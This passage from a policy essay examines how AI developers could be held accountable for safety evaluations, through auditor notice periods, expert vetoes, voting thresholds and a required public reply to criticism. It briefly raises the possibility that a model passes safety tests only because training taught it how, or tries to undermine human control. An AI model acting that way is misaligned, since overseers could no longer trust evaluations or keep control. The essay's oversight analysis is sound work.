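Regulators with legal authority may not use it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access and powers that METR lacks, but when the bank collapsed in March 2023, 31 of their findings against it were still unresolved. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough to get the problems fixed.

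Anthropic could make its arrangement more like a bank's without waiting for a law. Gyges suggests an agreement that gives a real auditor enforceable powers as well as the right to publish. A long notice period would be simpler. If METR published a report every three months, as Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had to give six months' notice, METR could publish about two more reports after Anthropic told it to leave. Anthropic would then have less reason to remove METR over one unfavorable report, because removal wouldn't immediately stop the reports. Meta did something similar with money when it funded the Oversight Board through a trust that it can't revoke.

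### Alder and Birch

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, show why the forum matters as much as the explanation. Both run the easy biology test from the earlier example, get the same results and conclude that their models are safe to sell.

Suppose an AI developer, Alder, publishes the figures from a safety test. A biologist shows that the test couldn't have revealed a dangerous model, and other experts agree with her, but Alder doesn't reply or change anything. Another developer, Birch, gets no objections because it publishes nothing.

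The public faces the same risk from both models, and neither developer is accountable to the biologist. Alder has been transparent, but it had no duty to answer her and didn't. Alder has still behaved better than Birch, which has given outsiders nothing to act on. Alder's customers can stop relying on its claim, an attorney general can cite the objection if Alder repeats the claim, and another expert can ask for a better test next time.

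But Birch could sign the White House accord, keep all its promises, and still publish nothing. Its auditor would confirm that the test had run as intended, and the board committee would receive the report. Birch would then be accountable to its own directors, perhaps more so than Alder is to its directors. That has some value if the directors ask good questions, but it does little for the biologist, or for people whom the model could harm and who have no say in who sits on the board.

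If Alder had to reply to her, it could repeat the test with a harder task, produce other evidence that the model was safe, or admit that it had none. It could also answer poorly, but the answer would at least be public. Nobody can question a test they haven't heard of, so Birch would first need a duty to publish its figures.

### Should outside criticism bind?

The case for giving outsiders a veto starts with the fact that accountability in Bovens's sense comes after a decision is made. This works reasonably well when a minister wastes money, because parliament can replace the minister and recover some of it, but it works badly when a mistake could kill thousands of people. The developer also profits from releasing the model, while most of the people at risk have no share in the profit or the decision. If a competent outsider has good reason to think that a release could be catastrophic,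 it seems reckless to leave the final decision to the company.

Other industries already accept such limits. An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The agency consults outside experts, but they have no veto. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its expert advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. A veto over AI models could work in the same way, with a public authority considering expert criticism and making the final decision, so the case for one doesn't depend on trusting any particular critic.

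One objection to letting outside experts block a release is that experts disagree. METR wrote in November that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence on the speed of Anthropic's research. If a single sceptical expert could stop a release, safe models would often stay off the market.

The size of this problem depends on how many experts have to agree. Suppose five experts review a model independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of objecting if the model is safe and a 70 per cent chance if it is dangerous.

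| Rule for blocking a release | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one expert can block it | 41% | 99.8% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 84% |

Requiring a majority nearly eliminates false alarms but lets through about one dangerous model in six. The better rule depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. Real experts read the same papers and often make the same mistakes, so both rules would be less reliable than these figures suggest. Disagreement is a strong reason not to give each critic a veto, but a much weaker reason to leave the decision entirely to the developer, because its staff disagree too.

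A more serious objection is that auditors have no settled standard to apply. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing audits too early, at least for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a safety test only because training taught it how to pass. Companies' claims are also too vague to verify or refute. Cotra thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

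If Cotra is right, an authority with a veto would have to rely heavily on its own judgment of each model. It might block a safe model because its staff were nervous, or approve a dangerous one because the company had completed the paperwork. A fixed standard could make things worse if it rewarded companies for passing a test that measured the wrong thing.

However, the lack of a standard also weakens the developer's position, because a company can't be confident that a risk is low if nobody can measure it well. Cotra still wants developers to slow down where necessary. Her objection is mainly about timing, since she expects that the whole industry will probably need shared standards that someone enforces, including internationally.

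The objection is also weaker for some risks than for others. People can see that the hypothetical biology test was too easy without having a complete science of AI. An authority could start with faults like this one and require the developer to repair the test before relying on the result, without having to decide how dangerous the model was.

The remaining objection to giving critics a veto is that they are unaccountable. Voters don't choose METR's staff, and nobody can make the staff explain a mistaken judgement. If an evaluator with a veto wrongly delayed a model for a year, the people it would have helped would have no way to complain. Gyges's criticism of METR is also a reason not to give METR a veto. An organisation with close ties to a developer could use that power to approve the developer's models, and its approval would reassure people much more than it should because it could have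 refused.

As a partial remedy, Cotra suggests that evaluators publish their evidence and methods so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Publication makes evaluators answerable to their peers, although a developer can undermine this by redacting the evidence. An evaluator with a power as serious as a veto would need more supervision, including a right of appeal to a court. That is another reason to give the power to a public authority, as the EU has done for models already on the market.

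### A required public reply

Lawmakers could also require developers to reply publicly to serious criticism by a deadline, while leaving the decision with the company. This suits a field in which experts disagree, because a developer could still reject criticism it thought was wrong, as long as it explained why. A developer could promise the same thing voluntarily, as Meta did.

The duty would need limits, because a large developer might receive thousands of complaints a year, many careless or repetitive, and staff who had to answer them all would have less time for safety work. Lawmakers could restrict the duty to findings from external reviewers and auditors, plus objections that a neutral body selected from those submitted by everyone else. The biologist could then submit her objection without a contract with the company, and the neutral body would discard complaints that made no specific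 point.

The reply should state whether the company accepts the criticism, what it will do and by when, or why it will do nothing. If the answer depends on confidential evidence, the company could show it to the reviewer, who would say publicly whether it answered the objection. Someone outside the company should keep the list of promises, since promises can go unchecked when nobody has the job of following them up, as in the coroners' system.

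The deadlines in other fields are too long for many AI decisions. OpenAI released Astra within a month of announcing its concerns, so a company with 56 or 90 days to reply could release a model long before it had to answer. A deadline of 14 days might work for criticism that arrives before a release, with more time allowed if the reply requires new experiments.

Developers would probably have their lawyers write the replies, and lawyers who fear a lawsuit will admit as little as possible. If the rule only required a reply, "We have considered this feedback carefully" would satisfy it. The rule could prevent the most evasive replies by requiring a response to each specific point and letting the critic publish a short rejoinder. Companies would still evade some points, but readers could compare their replies with the objections. At present, readers can't do this for DeepMind's safety case,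 because there is no public reply to its six reviewers.

A duty to reply also needs a penalty. A fine might not deter a company that expects to earn billions from a new model. It would be more effective to bar a developer from releasing the model until it has answered every objection that the neutral body accepted before a set deadline. The developer could avoid any delay by replying on time, even if it rejected the whole criticism. Critics might try to hold up a release with endless questions, so the neutral body would have to enforce the deadline and refuse repeated objections.

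This would stop a developer from ignoring the biologist, but the developer could still give her a poor answer and release the model. For most disagreements about a test or a safeguard, that is probably an acceptable risk, because others can read the answer and the developer can correct the mistake later. The risk is much harder to accept if the mistake could cause a catastrophe. In that case, someone outside the developer should be able to delay the release while experts examine the answer.
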